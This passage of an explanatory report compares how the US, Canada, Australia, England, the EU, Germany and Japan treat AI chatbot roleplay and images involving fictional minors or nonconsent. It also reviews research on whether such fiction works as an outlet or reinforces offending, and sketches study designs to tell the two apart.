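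If he has the same chat with a hosted service, his messages and the replies travel between him and the company's computers. Both could fall under section 1462 if the chat is obscene, and *Stanley* doesn't protect material in transit. Whorley's emails are the nearest precedent, although Whorley was writing to other people. None of the cases described here involved a chatbot's replies, so a prosecutor would be asking a court to extend the law. The company could also be at risk, especially if it charges for access. Its lawyers would point out that Arthur received each story and chose to upload it, whereas an automated service produces text that no employee has read. That defence would be weaker if the company advertised such scenes or ignored complaints about them.

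In the third version he generates a picture of the invented child and keeps it at home. The Anderegg decision protects him from a charge of possessing an obscene image because he lives in Wisconsin, one of the three states that the Seventh Circuit covers. No such ruling binds the courts in most of the country. Prosecutors in Wisconsin could still charge him with producing the image, or with receiving it if an online service made it for him. If the picture looked like a photograph, they could also charge him under the child pornography laws, and he would then have to prove that nobody used a real child to make it.

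The law is strictest when someone alters a photograph of a real child to make a sexual image. Federal law defines child pornography to include an image modified so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Prosecutors don't need to show that the image is obscene. Keeping it at home probably wouldn't protect the maker either, because the image harms a real child and so the reasoning in *Osborne* applies. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), the Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had put real children's faces on pornographic images of adults.

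A 2026 case shows how these categories can overlap. A jury in Springfield, Missouri, convicted a man named Koppenhaver of receiving child pornography and of using AI to produce obscene images. The Justice Department reported that he had used an AI image website to depict female celebrities as minors suffering sexual abuse, and had edited nude pictures of himself into photographs of nude girls. He also had images of real abuse. The celebrities were adults, so the rule about identifiable minors may not cover pictures made from their adult photographs. Obscenity law can still apply because it doesn't require a real child.

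## How other countries treat fictional child abuse and rape scenes

In Canada, publishing a sexual story about a fictional child carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. England bans possessing obscene drawings of such a child but not stories, and Japan's child pornography law covers neither. Countries' laws differ mainly in whether they cover fictional children, whether they cover text, whether they exempt work that someone makes and keeps in private, and how they treat characters who only seem to be children.

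| Jurisdiction | Fictional children | Text | Private creation | Apparent minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Covered | Covered if it mainly describes abuse for a sexual purpose, or if it encourages abuse | Exempt if one person makes it alone and shows nobody | Images of anyone "depicted as" under 18 |
| Australia | Covered | Covered if reasonable people would find it offensive | Not exempt | Anyone who seems to be, or "is implied to be", a child |
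| England and Wales | Covered in images | Covered only if it is obscene and someone publishes it | Exempt for most text, not for images | Depends on the impression an image gives |
| EU directive of 2011 | Covered in realistic images | Not covered | States may exempt realistic images that stay private | Anyone "appearing to be a child", though states may exempt real adults |
| Germany | Covered | Covered if someone distributes it | Exempt unless the result is realistic | Adults whom a viewer would clearly take for minors |
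| Japan | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Canada's exception for private writing

Section 163.1 of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) covers writing that advocates or counsels illegal sexual activity with someone under 18. It also covers writing with no such message if its "dominant characteristic" is the description of that activity for a sexual purpose. A roleplay written for arousal could easily meet that second test. The section provides a defence for work with a legitimate purpose in areas such as art, education or medicine, but only if the work poses no undue risk of harm to people under 18.

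The private-use exception comes from *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), in which the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether the ban on possession violated freedom of expression. Robin Sharpe had photographs of boys and stories he had written himself, and two lower courts had ruled in his favour. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but a majority exempted private recordings of lawful sexual activity, and writing or pictures "created by the accused alone, and held by the accused alone", for personal use only (quoted in York University's *The Sharpe decision on possession and distribution of child pornography*). The judges gave a teenager's confidential diary as an example of the second.

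In *R v Fisher*, a 2022 case that the online legal guide Criminal Notebook quotes, a Saskatchewan appeal judge explained that such material might feed fantasies and distort someone's thinking. The Supreme Court had decided that its value as expression outweighed that harm, largely because one person had made it and nobody else would see it.

At a later trial, a judge acquitted Sharpe over his stories, partly because they described abuse without advocating it. In 2005 Parliament added the "dominant characteristic" test, which can cover stories that don't advocate abuse. Prosecutors used the wider definition against ordinary fiction when they charged the Quebec horror writer Yvan Godbout over a scene of abuse in a novel. In 2020 a judge acquitted him and held that parts of the law were unconstitutional.

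The exception probably does not cover a chatbot roleplay. A user who runs a model on his own computer could argue that the software is a writing tool, like a word processor, and that he alone created the text. A prosecutor would answer that the model wrote half of it. The user of a hosted service has a weaker argument because the company also stores the conversation. He might also commit the separate offence of accessing the material, which includes knowingly causing someone to transmit it to him.

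### An adult character in an Australian novel

Australian law covers material that describes a child as well as material that depicts one. In New South Wales, the definition includes a person who "is, appears to be or is implied to be" under 16, if reasonable people would find the portrayal offensive. Any assessment of offensiveness must consider the material's literary, artistic or educational merit. The federal offences cover material that people send or access online, and they set the age at 18. Australian courts have long applied these laws to invented characters. In *McEwen v Simmons* (2008), a New South Wales judge held that they covered pornographic cartoons of the children in *The Simpsons*.

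A court recently applied the definition to a character whose stated age was 18. Lauren Mastrosa, a Sydney author, wrote a novel about a young woman who role-plays as a toddler with an older man. She released it to 21 advance readers in March 2025, before police arrested her. In February 2026 the court found her guilty of producing, possessing and distributing child abuse material (1News, *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds*, 2026). The character's stated age did not prevent a conviction because, according to Bolza in *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book*, the judge found that the description left readers picturing a man with a young child.

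Mastrosa received an 18-month community corrections order and eight years on the Child Protection Register. Her lawyer said she had set out to write an erotic book and made a mistake. Bolza's *Charity worker appeals conviction over child abuse book* reported that she had appealed, with a hearing due in June 2026. A Local Court decision doesn't bind other courts, but the conviction should worry any platform that accepts "she is 18" as an answer to every complaint about a childlike character.

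Since March 2026, codes registered by Australia's eSafety regulator have also required AI companions capable of sexual conversations to check users' ages and keep children away from that content. Companies that break the codes risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Verifying that a user is an adult does not make a sexual scene with a child character lawful.

### One reader is enough in England

English law covers text mainly through the Obscene Publications Act 1959, which treats something as obscene if, taken as a whole, it tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read it. The offence is publishing obscene material or holding it for publication for gain. A story that its writer keeps private is therefore legal, unless it contains advice on abusing children, which is an offence to possess.

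*R v GS* (2012) is the closest English case to a private roleplay. Police found records of nine internet chats on a man's computer, in which he and an unidentified person had exchanged fantasies about abusing children. The prosecution accepted that the chats were fantasy. The trial judge stopped the case, comparing the pair to two people talking alone in a room and calling the conversation revolting but not criminal. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that sending a message to one person publishes it, and that the message is obscene if it tends to corrupt that person.

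This reasoning is harder to apply to a chatbot because a language model can't be corrupted. If nobody at the company reads the user's messages, the user probably hasn't published anything obscene. The chatbot's replies do reach a human reader, so the company is at greater legal risk under this Act than the user. It could rely on a defence for publishers who haven't examined the material and had no reasonable cause to suspect it was obscene, but a company that advertises such scenes would struggle to do so.

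The user could be prosecuted too. *Obscene Publications*, the Crown Prosecution Service's (CPS) guidance for prosecutors, also lists the offence of sending an obscene message over a public communications network. For that offence, "obscene" has its everyday meaning, so prosecutors don't have to show that the message might corrupt anyone.

A company couldn't argue in its defense that its users already had the sexual interest. According to the CPS, the 1959 Act also protects people who are already corrupted, and it protects "the addict from feeding or increasing his addiction". English obscenity law therefore treats feeding an existing interest as a harm, which is close to the opposite of the outlet hypothesis.

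The CPS tells prosecutors that content about nonconsensual activity is likely to be obscene, and that they should distinguish it from activity in which someone consents "to relinquish control". Under that guidance, a scene in which a character agrees to be tied up is fairly safe legally, while a kidnapping scene is riskier, even if every character is an invented adult. Prosecutors must also decide whether a case is in the public interest. They consider how obscene the material is, how large any business behind it is, and whether children are likely to see it.

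The best-known modern prosecution over a written story of this kind was of Darryn Walker, who had posted one online about the rape and murder of the members of Girls Aloud, a real pop group. The prosecution dropped the case in 2009 after an expert reported that people were unlikely to find the story unless they were looking for it. Such roleplay may still be unlawful, but an adult who writes it with a chatbot in private seems unlikely to be prosecuted.

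Owning a realistic picture of the same scene carries a much greater legal risk. JD Spicer Zeb's *Guide to UK Pornography Laws 2026* (2026) explains that possessing an extreme pornographic image, such as one showing nonconsensual penetration, carries up to three years in prison. The image must be explicit and realistic, and also grossly offensive, disgusting or obscene. The law doesn't cover text, but it can apply to an image even if the people in it were acting.

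### Adults who pretend to be children

English law deals with apparent age mostly in rules about pictures. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child, which includes drawings and cartoons of imaginary children. The image must be pornographic, it must also be grossly offensive, disgusting or obscene, and its content must fall within a list in the Act. If the predominant impression is that the person is a child, the image counts even if some physical features are adult or a caption states an adult age.

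Until recently this left a gap for pornography in which adult actors play children. Baroness Bertin, who had led a review of pornography for the government, tried to close it in the House of Lords in December 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records her proposal to extend the law on indecent photographs to cover images of such actors. She also proposed an offence of producing or sharing content that celebrates child sexual abuse, including text on internet forums.

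The government proposed a narrower offence in April 2026, arguing in *New laws to crackdown on harmful pornography* (2026) that the material "risks normalising child sexual abuse". Section 107 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to possess or publish a pornographic image if a reasonable person would think that the people in it are real and that at least one of them is, or is pretending to be, under 16. The reasonable person can take account of sound or information that comes with the image, such as its title. The maximum sentence is three years in prison for possession and five for publication. According to JD Spicer Zeb, the offence came into force in England and Wales on 6 November 2026.

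Under the Act, a person isn't pretending to be under 16 if it would be "fanciful" to think they actually were. This would presumably excuse a middle-aged actor in a school uniform. The Australian judge made no such allowance for a character who was openly 18. This may be partly because viewers can see whether an actor looks the age of the part, while readers have only the description.

Section 107 applies to AI-generated images that look real, but not to written roleplay. If an app produces a realistic picture during a chat, the user could face more serious legal consequences for the picture than for everything he typed before it. The chat could still matter, because it might count as information associated with the picture.

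### Britain's rules for chatbots

The Act also criminalises making, possessing or supplying a tool, such as a program or online service, made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. A government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that the offence is aimed at AI models optimised for this purpose. The offence doesn't cover a chatbot that produces only text, and it didn't take effect when the Act became law.

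The House of Lords wanted to go further, and on 18 March 2026 it approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) reported. The government opposed them. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), a minister argued instead for a power to bring chatbots under the existing Online Safety Act through regulations. The minister said regulations would let the government consult experts and target the rules.

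The power would fill a gap in the Online Safety Act. The *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), in which the two ministers describe the power, explains that the Act applies to services that let users share content or search the web, but not to a chatbot that draws answers only from its own model and has no sharing function. A site where people publish characters for one another therefore has legal duties that a private companion app may lack, although the conversations on both could be identical. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) lists new government powers among the changes that became law in April 2026, but the gap remains until ministers use the power over chatbots.

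### Europe, Japan and the United Nations treaty

The European Union's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse sets a minimum that member states can exceed. It covers realistic images of invented children but not text. Member states may exempt these images if someone makes and keeps them for private use, no real abuse material was used to make them, and there is no risk that they will spread.

In February 2024, the European Commission proposed a revised directive that would extend the definition of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to manuals on how to commit abuse and to realistic "reproductions or representations" of a child, which is meant to cover AI-generated material. The European Parliament's position of June 2025 would also criminalize using AI systems designed or adapted mainly for such offences. Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on one text before it can replace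 the 2011 directive, and each country must then change its own law. During 2026, EU lawmakers also worked on amending the AI Act to prohibit AI tools that generate CSAM or intimate images of people without their consent. These plans mainly cover images and abuse manuals, so neither amounts to a general ban on written roleplay.

Germany already goes further than the 2011 directive by punishing people who distribute pornographic writing about children, even if the children are invented. Possessing such material is a crime only if it shows a real or realistic event. Germany's highest criminal court held in 2013 that text alone doesn't do this, so a person may keep such a story but not send it to a friend. Germany also bans distributing violent pornography, so a company that supplied explicit rape scenes between fictional adults would risk prosecution there too.

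Japan's child pornography law protects only real children. When parliament banned possession in 2014, it left out manga and animation after publishers and artists objected. A general obscenity law still applies to anyone who distributes explicit drawings or text.

Countries with laws as different as Canada's and Japan's could both comply with the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Article 14 requires countries to criminalise sexual abuse material that depicts children. The definition of that material must cover visual content and "may include written or audio content". A country can also limit its offence to material that represents an existing person or visually depicts abuse, and it would then have no duty to punish a text chat about an invented child. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to come into force.

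### What a company serving all of them must do

A company that offers the same chatbot in Canada, Australia and Britain has to refuse sexual scenes with minor characters in text as well as in images. It can't rely on a character's stated age, because of the Australian novel, so the safe course is to judge apparent age from the whole scene. At least in Australia, it also needs age checks to keep children out of sexual conversations between adult characters. If the chatbot generates images, British law gives the company a further reason to block realistic pictures of adults playing children and sexual pictures of real adults who haven't consented.

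Testing these safeguards can be legally risky, because producing an illegal image can itself be a crime, even in a test. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the British government create defences for testers it authorises, covering obscene text as well as images. A company would be unwise to let staff run such tests in Britain without that protection.

In theory the company could apply each country's rules only to users there. Moving its servers abroad wouldn't be enough to avoid English law, because the Crown Prosecution Service says English courts can try someone who uploads obscene material overseas if a person in England downloads it. That principle comes from the case of Stephane Perrin, whom a jury convicted over a web page. The appeal judges upheld his conviction despite the worry, noted in a summary of *Regina v Perrin*, that applying every country's law to the internet could lead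 to "the most restrictive laws being universally applied".

For characters who are minors, the worry that strict countries will set policy everywhere is largely justified. Companies can't always tell where a user is, and people can disguise their location. It is also simpler to train one model to refuse than to maintain a separate version for Japan. Few large companies want to defend the scenes they would lose, and a mistake could lead to a criminal investigation in a country where they have offices and staff. Canada and Australia can therefore determine a company's policy without being its biggest markets, as long as they are worth more to it than this one kind of roleplay.

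Nonconsent roleplay between fictional adults has more customers than child abuse roleplay, the laws against it are vaguer, and prosecutors rarely apply them to private text. A company could reasonably offer it to verified adults in some countries and switch it off in others, as streaming services do with films. The strictest country has little influence over an operator with no staff, offices or bank accounts there. Such an operator can withdraw, as Chub AI did from Australia, or ignore the law until an app store or payment firm objects.

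## Does simulated child abuse replace or encourage real offending?

Laws against fictional child abuse rest partly on the belief that it endangers real children, while people who defend it as an outlet believe it protects some children. As of early December 2026, no known study had followed people who roleplay with child characters on chatbots and recorded whether they later offend. The evidence comes instead from national crime figures and from research on fictional material in general, childlike dolls and CSAM. Most of it compares different people at a single point in time, which is a poor way to find out how the material affects them.

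### What each hypothesis predicts

Both hypotheses concern how the same person would behave with and without the fiction. If the outlet hypothesis is true, a man who takes up roleplay with minor characters will view less CSAM, or be less likely to approach a child, than he otherwise would. If he loses the roleplay, his risk will rise again. The reinforcement hypothesis predicts the opposite in both situations. Desbuleux and Fuss (2024) mention in *Child-like sex dolls* that such material may have no measurable effect, a possibility that both camps often overlook.

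The effect could also vary from person to person. A chatbot might satisfy one man enough to keep him away from abuse images but give another the confidence to message a child. It might even do both to the same man, which a study would miss if it combined all offences into one score.

Some people who view CSAM may initially have had no attraction to children and come to the material through increasingly extreme adult pornography. *Crossing the Line*, a study of that route, argues that growth in CSAM use does not necessarily mean that sexual deviance has grown. The outlet hypothesis applies poorly to these people because they have no long-standing urge for the fiction to satisfy.

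### Attraction, viewing and contact

For *Differentiating Men With Sexual Interest in Children*, Woodlock, Whitten and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,918 men in Australia, Britain and the United States and weighted the answers to match each country's male population. They asked separately about sexual interest in children aged 15 or younger and about sexual behaviour involving anyone under 18.

| Men who reported | Share |
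|---|---|
| Neither interest nor behaviour | 83.5% |
| Interest only | 5.5% |
| Behaviour only | 6.4% |
| Both | 4.6% |

More than half of the men who reported such behaviour reported no such interest. The different age limits explain some of this, since a man who is attracted to 17-year-olds and has had sex with one would count under behaviour but not interest. Some of that behaviour was legal where it happened. Even so, researchers can't use attraction as a proxy for offending, or infer attraction from an offence.

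*Identifying the Demographic and Internet Use Characteristics of Technology-Facilitated Child Sex Offenders* (Salter, Whitten and colleagues, 2026), which used the same survey, found that 4.3 percent of Australian men had flirted or had sexual conversations online with someone under 18, while 2.5 percent had deliberately viewed sexual material showing someone under 18. The figures were 3.7 and 2.9 percent for British men, and 5.9 and 5.1 percent for American men. At least some of the men who had these conversations had therefore not deliberately viewed the material. Chatbot roleplay most resembles the online conversations, which a study of image viewing alone would not measure.

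*Distinguishing Pedohebephebophilic Actors and Non-Actors* (Chronos and Jahnke, 2025) combined 34 studies, drawn from 22 datasets, to test 50 possible differences between people who act on an attraction to minors and people who don't. The largest difference was in intelligence, with people who had offended scoring 0.86 standard deviations lower. They also reported more stigma (0.61), more therapy (0.43) and more sexual abuse in their own childhoods (0.38).

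These comparisons can't establish causes. An arrest brings stigma and often compulsory therapy, so both may result from offending. The gap in intelligence could partly reflect recruitment if researchers found many of the offenders through courts and prisons and many of the others through internet forums. None of the largest differences concerned fictional material.

### The darknet forum survey

The most relevant data come from a conference poster, *Not all Child Sexual Exploitation Material (CSEM) users are the same* (Samithamby, Quinten and Babchishin, 2025). The researchers, from Carleton University in Canada, analysed anonymous answers from users of a darknet forum for people attracted to children. They compared people who had viewed only fictional material, such as animation or AI-generated images, with people who had viewed both fictional material and CSAM. Only 12 people had viewed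 CSAM alone.

| What people reported | Fiction only (1,196 people) | Both kinds (1,807 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual contact with a child offline | 0.5% | 7.8% |
| Flirting or sexual conversation with a real child | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Paying a child, or giving gifts, for online sexual material | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| An arrest, charge or conviction for a sexual offence | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| Flirting or sexual conversation with a fictional child | 38.5% | 39.0% |

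The tables cover 3,003 people, but the abstract gives a total of 2,949, with 1,177 in the fiction-only group and 1,760 in the other. This discrepancy barely changes the percentages.

Contact offending was about 16 times as common among people who viewed both fiction and CSAM as among those who viewed only fiction, although only six people in the fiction-only group reported it, so the ratio is imprecise. The difference doesn't establish the outlet hypothesis, that fiction keeps people away from children, because the groups differ by definition in whether they have viewed CSAM, which is already a serious crime. Anyone who started with fiction and moved on to CSAM is counted in the group that viewed both, so the fiction-only group would look safe even if such escalation were common.

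The abuse may also come before the use of images. Lievesley and colleagues describe a model of CSAM use in which some people use images to relive child abuse they have already committed. The poster doesn't establish whether the abuse or the image use came first.

The result for fictional children is the most relevant to chatbots, although the question covered roleplay, avatars and AI-generated characters together. Such conversations were equally common in both groups, so they are unlikely to explain the gap in contact offending. They could still raise or lower the risk within each group. Samithamby and colleagues could check this with their existing data by comparing people in the same group who did and didn't roleplay, but their published tables don't include that comparison.

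Respondents also rated their willingness to do various things on a scale from 1 to 5. For offline sexual contact with a child, 79.2 percent of the fiction-only group chose the lowest score and 5.0 percent the highest. In the group that viewed both kinds, 37.3 percent chose the lowest and 24.5 percent the highest. About two-fifths of the fiction-only group also expressed at least some willingness to watch pornography with a real child.

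Roughly a fifth of the fiction-only group admitted some willingness to have contact with a child, while one in 200 reported having done it. Fiction may keep some of them from offending. Fear of prison, conscience or a lack of opportunity would produce the same pattern, and people may also tick a 2 for an act they would never commit.

After adjustment for the other factors, people with higher scores for attitudes that excuse offending also had nearly three times the odds of having viewed both kinds. The odds were twice as high for people who knew someone who possessed CSAM, and 65 percent higher for those with a stronger attraction to children. People with these characteristics might be more dangerous to children whatever they watched. But the viewing could also have caused some of the attitudes, so the adjustment can't fully separate the two explanations.

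### How the same gap can mean different things

Suppose a researcher surveys 4,000 people and finds that 10 of the 2,000 who view only fiction (0.5 percent) have abused a child in person, compared with 160 of the 2,000 who view both fiction and CSAM (8 percent).

Selection alone could produce these numbers, even if fiction changed nobody's behaviour. Suppose people are either cautious or reckless. Cautious people never abuse a child, and one reckless person in ten does, whatever they view. Cautious people also tend to avoid CSAM, so only 100 of the fiction-only group are reckless, compared with 1,600 of the other group. That makes 10 people who abuse a child in the fiction-only group and 160 in the other.

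A protective effect could produce them too. If everyone started with the same 8 percent risk, but fiction reduced it to 0.5 percent for people who accept it as a substitute, the fiction-only group would have 10 abusers instead of 160. The people who view both kinds don't accept the substitute, so 160 of them would still abuse a child.

The survey's results are possible even if fiction increases abuse. In the example of the cautious and reckless people, suppose that only 5 percent of the reckless would have abused a child if they had never seen any fiction, and that fiction doubles this to 10 percent. The survey would again find 10 abusers in one group and 160 in the other.

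| If the cause is | Abusers the survey finds | Abusers if the fiction had never existed |
|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 170 | 170 |
| A protective effect | 170 | 320 |
| Selection and a harmful effect | 170 | 85 |

An effective ban would leave the number of abusers unchanged in the first row, raise it by 150 in the second and lower it by 85 in the third. The researcher's survey results would be the same in all three cases.

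A good measure of recklessness would help researchers distinguish selection from a protective effect. If selection explains the whole difference, equally reckless people will offend at the same rate in both groups, but if there is a protective effect, their rates will differ. Researchers can't use that comparison to detect a harmful effect of fiction, because everyone in both groups has viewed it. For that, they also need a group of people who are attracted to children and use no such material, which the Carleton comparison lacks.

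### Fictional material and stated willingness

Lievesley and Harper (2026), in *Understanding the use of child-related sexual fantasy and fictional sexual materials*, ran two surveys of people attracted to children, with 265 and 733 participants. More than half fantasised about children every day or nearly every day. In the larger survey, people who used fictional sexual material about children reported more willingness to offend, but the link disappeared once Lievesley and Harper accounted for other factors. Willingness was lower among people with greater sexual satisfaction and higher among those with permissive attitudes to sex between adults and children.

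The result counts against a simple claim that fiction makes people want to offend, but the adjustment may have removed part of a real effect. If fiction makes a man's attitudes more permissive, and those attitudes make him more willing to offend, comparing only people with the same attitudes would hide that harm. Adjusting for sexual satisfaction could hide a benefit in the same way, because satisfaction is one of the ways an outlet is supposed to work. Researchers would have to measure people repeatedly to see whether the fiction or the attitudes came first.

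When Lievesley and colleagues reviewed the field in 2023, they found so little data on this population that they turned to research on pornography and sexual aggression among people in general. They also looked at how closely people's fantasies match their behaviour. In one study, the match was closer among people with a high sex drive for most of the interests covered, but weaker for sexual interest in children. Another team couldn't check that exception because too few of its participants reported sexual activity with a child, and an effect that depends on so few people is a weak basis for a rule.

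### What doll owners report

Dolls are closer to roleplay than pictures are in one respect, because the owner acts out a scene instead of watching one. *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls* (Harper and Lievesley, 2022) compared people attracted to children who owned a childlike doll with people who had the same attraction but didn't own one. According to the review by Desbuleux and Fuss, the owners were less aroused by hypothetical abuse, or less inclined towards it, even after adjustment for how strongly they were attracted to children. The two groups didn't differ in the offending they admitted to.

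The owners also had fewer antisocial traits, which would make them less likely to offend with or without a doll. Realistic dolls cost about $1,000 to $10,000, and doll owners in general tend to be employed and fairly well off. Chatbots cost little or nothing, so their users may be a less stable group, and any benefit from dolls might not extend to them.

Other doll research relies on what owners remember and choose to disclose. In one online survey, owners attracted to children said they had become less sexually compulsive since buying a doll, and some said they were less interested in real children. Desbuleux and Fuss also interviewed owners, most of them in Germany, about the effects of a ban. Germany outlawed childlike dolls in 2021. Few of the owners had given up their dolls. A minority said they now posed a greater risk to children because they had lost an outlet.

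That last claim describes the harm a ban would cause if the outlet hypothesis is right. But the people making it wanted their dolls back, and they were predicting or describing their own risk, with no independent measure of it. Desbuleux and Fuss conclude that current data don't indicate that dolls increase the risk of abuse. However, there are only a handful of studies, all based on self-report, and none followed owners over time, so they could easily have missed a moderate increase.

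### What studies of CSAM users can add

Most of what researchers know about how sexual material relates to offending concerns CSAM. In *Drawing the Line on Virtual Child Pornography* (2007), Malamuth and Huppin wrote that they knew of no research on virtual imagery and would assume that findings about real material applied to it. That assumption was reasonable for the pictures they had in mind, which viewers couldn't tell from photographs, but it is much less secure for a typed conversation with an invented character.

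Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Insoll and others in which people who viewed CSAM more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. Many participants feared that their viewing would lead to worse behaviour. They may be right, but a strong sex drive could cause both the viewing and the approaches to children. Lätth, Joleby and colleagues (2025), in *Child Sexual Abuse Material Users on the Darknet*, found some support for the link between sex drive and viewing. Among 160 anonymous users, those with more signs of hypersexuality spent more time viewing CSAM, although the correlation was modest, at about 0.3.

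Baskurt, O'Donaghy and Babchishin (2026), in *Understanding Variations Among Individuals With Child Sexual Exploitation Material Offences*, examined 332 men under supervision in British Columbia, of whom 238 had committed only CSAM offences and 94 had also committed a contact offence against a child. After combining these results with an earlier meta-analysis, the study found that men with both kinds of offence had longer criminal records, more violence in their past and more access to potential victims.

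Over roughly four years, one of the 238 CSAM-only offenders (0.4 percent) had a new contact offence on record, compared with four of the 94 who also had past contact offences (4.3 percent). New CSAM offences were about equally common in the two groups, at 3.4 and 3.2 percent. Past contact offending therefore helped to predict new contact offences but not new CSAM offences. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few new offences.

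The US Sentencing Commission, the agency that sets federal sentencing guidelines, published a larger follow-up study in 2021. It tracked 1,093 people who left prison or began probation in 2015 after crimes involving CSAM they had not produced. Within three years, police had rearrested 4.3 percent of them for a sex offence. The report also found that 48 percent of people sentenced for such crimes in 2019 had engaged in other aggravating sexual conduct before or alongside the CSAM offence. That category is broader than sexual contact with a child.

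The two numbers measure different things. The 48 percent covers everything investigators found in a person's past, and police may look harder at someone they already suspect of abusing a child. The 4.3 percent counts only those whom police caught over three years, during which many of these people knew they were under supervision. *Using survey data from offenders on the Dark Web* points out that most CSAM users are never detected and may differ from those who are.

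These studies make it unlikely that viewing abuse material always leads to contact offending. If most people convicted over real abuse material have no detected contact offence within the next few years, a typed scene about an invented child is unlikely to turn most of its users into abusers. A small increase in risk could still harm many children if large numbers of people took part. None of these studies tests the outlet hypothesis, because none compared people who had fiction with a similar group who did not.

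### AI images, and the missing chatbot studies

The largest recent survey to ask about AI images is the *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* (2026), which Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, commissioned from the Finnish charity Protect Children. When people typed terms related to CSAM into a dark-web search engine, the site withheld the results and offered them an anonymous survey and links to help. Of more than 20,000 people whose answers the charity analysed, 35 percent said they had viewed or created AI-generated abuse material.

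Some of the AI material that viewers saw depicted real children. In *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report*, a presentation of the results, Soloveva reports that 77 percent of those who had viewed AI material had seen completely AI-generated images, and 64 percent had seen altered pictures of real children. At least two-fifths had therefore seen both. Three in five respondents said they couldn't tell which images were AI-generated, so many can't have known whether they were looking at a real victim.

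Some respondents described AI images as a gateway. One said that "the novelty wears off" and that a person then needs to see the real thing. This testimony directly supports the reinforcement hypothesis, but the survey could reach only people who were searching for CSAM at the time. Someone who had replaced CSAM with AI images made on his own computer would have had no reason to run those searches, so the survey would have missed people for whom the substitute had worked, however many there are.

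Nobody has done even this much research on chatbots. The Carleton question about fictional children comes closest, but it combines AI characters with ordinary roleplay between people. So we can only guess whether a chat has a stronger or weaker effect than a picture.

### When a whole country changes

Milton Diamond and colleagues compared the same country at different times to try to avoid the problem of comparing different people. Their best-known paper, from 2011, is about the Czech Republic. The communist government had banned pornography. After it fell in 1989, pornography became widely available, and for years it wasn't a crime to possess CSAM. Reported child sexual abuse fell markedly. They pointed out that reports had also fallen in Denmark and Japan, which had gone through similar periods.

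People who defend simulated abuse often cite this work, but when a country leaves communism, its police, courts, schools and families all change, and people's readiness to report a crime may change too. National figures also can't show whether the people who used pornography were the ones who offended less, or separate the effect of CSAM from that of ordinary adult pornography, which far more people would have used.

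David Finkelhor and Lisa Jones found that confirmed cases of child sexual abuse in the United States fell by more than half between the early 1990s and 2010, while possessing CSAM was a federal crime. Abuse can evidently fall this much without legal access to such material. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also object that the national comparisons are natural experiments, in which researchers don't control the conditions.

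The comparisons are evidence against a strong version of the reinforcement hypothesis, in which access to sexual material reliably causes a wave of child abuse. If that were true, reported abuse would have been unlikely to fall so far while access was growing. Other changes over the same period could have hidden a smaller harmful effect.

### A study that could tell them apart

Researchers could begin by following the same people long enough to see what changes first. They could recruit adults attracted to children through prevention services and online forums, including some who use no fictional material. Every three months for two years, participants would report how much they had roleplayed with characters who are minors, and whether they had viewed CSAM, sent sexual messages to a child or sexually touched one. They would also answer questions about their attitudes, mood, drinking and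 sex drive.

The study would mainly compare each person with himself over time. If a man views less CSAM in the months after he roleplays more, his permanent traits can't be the reason, because he had them all along. This would remove most of the selection in the invented example, but it wouldn't account for things that change from month to month. A man who has just lost his job might spend more time on both chatbots and CSAM, which would make roleplay look more harmful than it is.

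A randomised trial could avoid the selection problem in surveys without giving anyone sexual material. Researchers would recruit people who already roleplay with minor characters and have asked for support. All of them would get a standard support programme, and a randomly chosen half would also get help to cut down on the roleplay. That half should view more CSAM than the others if roleplay works as an outlet, less if it reinforces the interest, and about the same amount if selection explains the whole gap in surveys. The results would apply to people who seek help, who may differ from those who don't.

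The size of the trial depends on which outcome researchers measure. Suppose 1 percent of one group and 0.5 percent of the other would abuse a child during the study. Researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If they measured CSAM viewing instead, and the shares were 40 and 35 percent, about 1,500 in each group would be enough. Less viewing would be a benefit in itself, but researchers couldn't assume that contact offending had fallen too.

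Even 3,000 volunteers would be hard to find and harder to keep for two years, but it is not an impossible number. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking*, by Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, reports an experiment with warning messages on a dark-web search engine that recorded more than 3 million searches for CSAM in 140 days.

Chatbots could also improve the measurements. *Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* suggests using sexual chats with AI to study behaviour that people describe unreliably in surveys. Software on a participant's device could record how long he roleplayed and which part he took, so researchers wouldn't have to rely on his memory. They should keep only those details, since the transcripts might be illegal to possess in Canada or Australia.

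### Ethical limits

Any trial would put children at risk without their knowledge or consent. This rules out the simplest experiment, in which researchers would give sexual roleplay with child characters to people who had never used it and wait to see who offended. It should also stop a company from leaving such roleplay on for a random half of its users.

A clinical trial that supplied material of this kind would be easier to defend if it enrolled only patients who already used something similar. Ó Ciardha and colleagues would require that the material not depict real children or be made from images of them. Desbuleux and Fuss think a trial with dolls would need close supervision and a special legal licence, and a chatbot made for the purpose would probably need both.

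If the outlet hypothesis is true, the trial that helps people to cut down will make some of them more dangerous. Researchers can justify it only while they don't know whether the half given extra help will do better, and the record of existing treatment suggests that they don't. Desbuleux and Fuss describe a six-year follow-up of men treated by Dunkelfeld, a German prevention project, in which 85.7 percent said they had offended sexually since therapy. Nearly all of those offences involved abuse images. The therapy may still have helped, but the follow-up can't show that it did because there was no untreated group.

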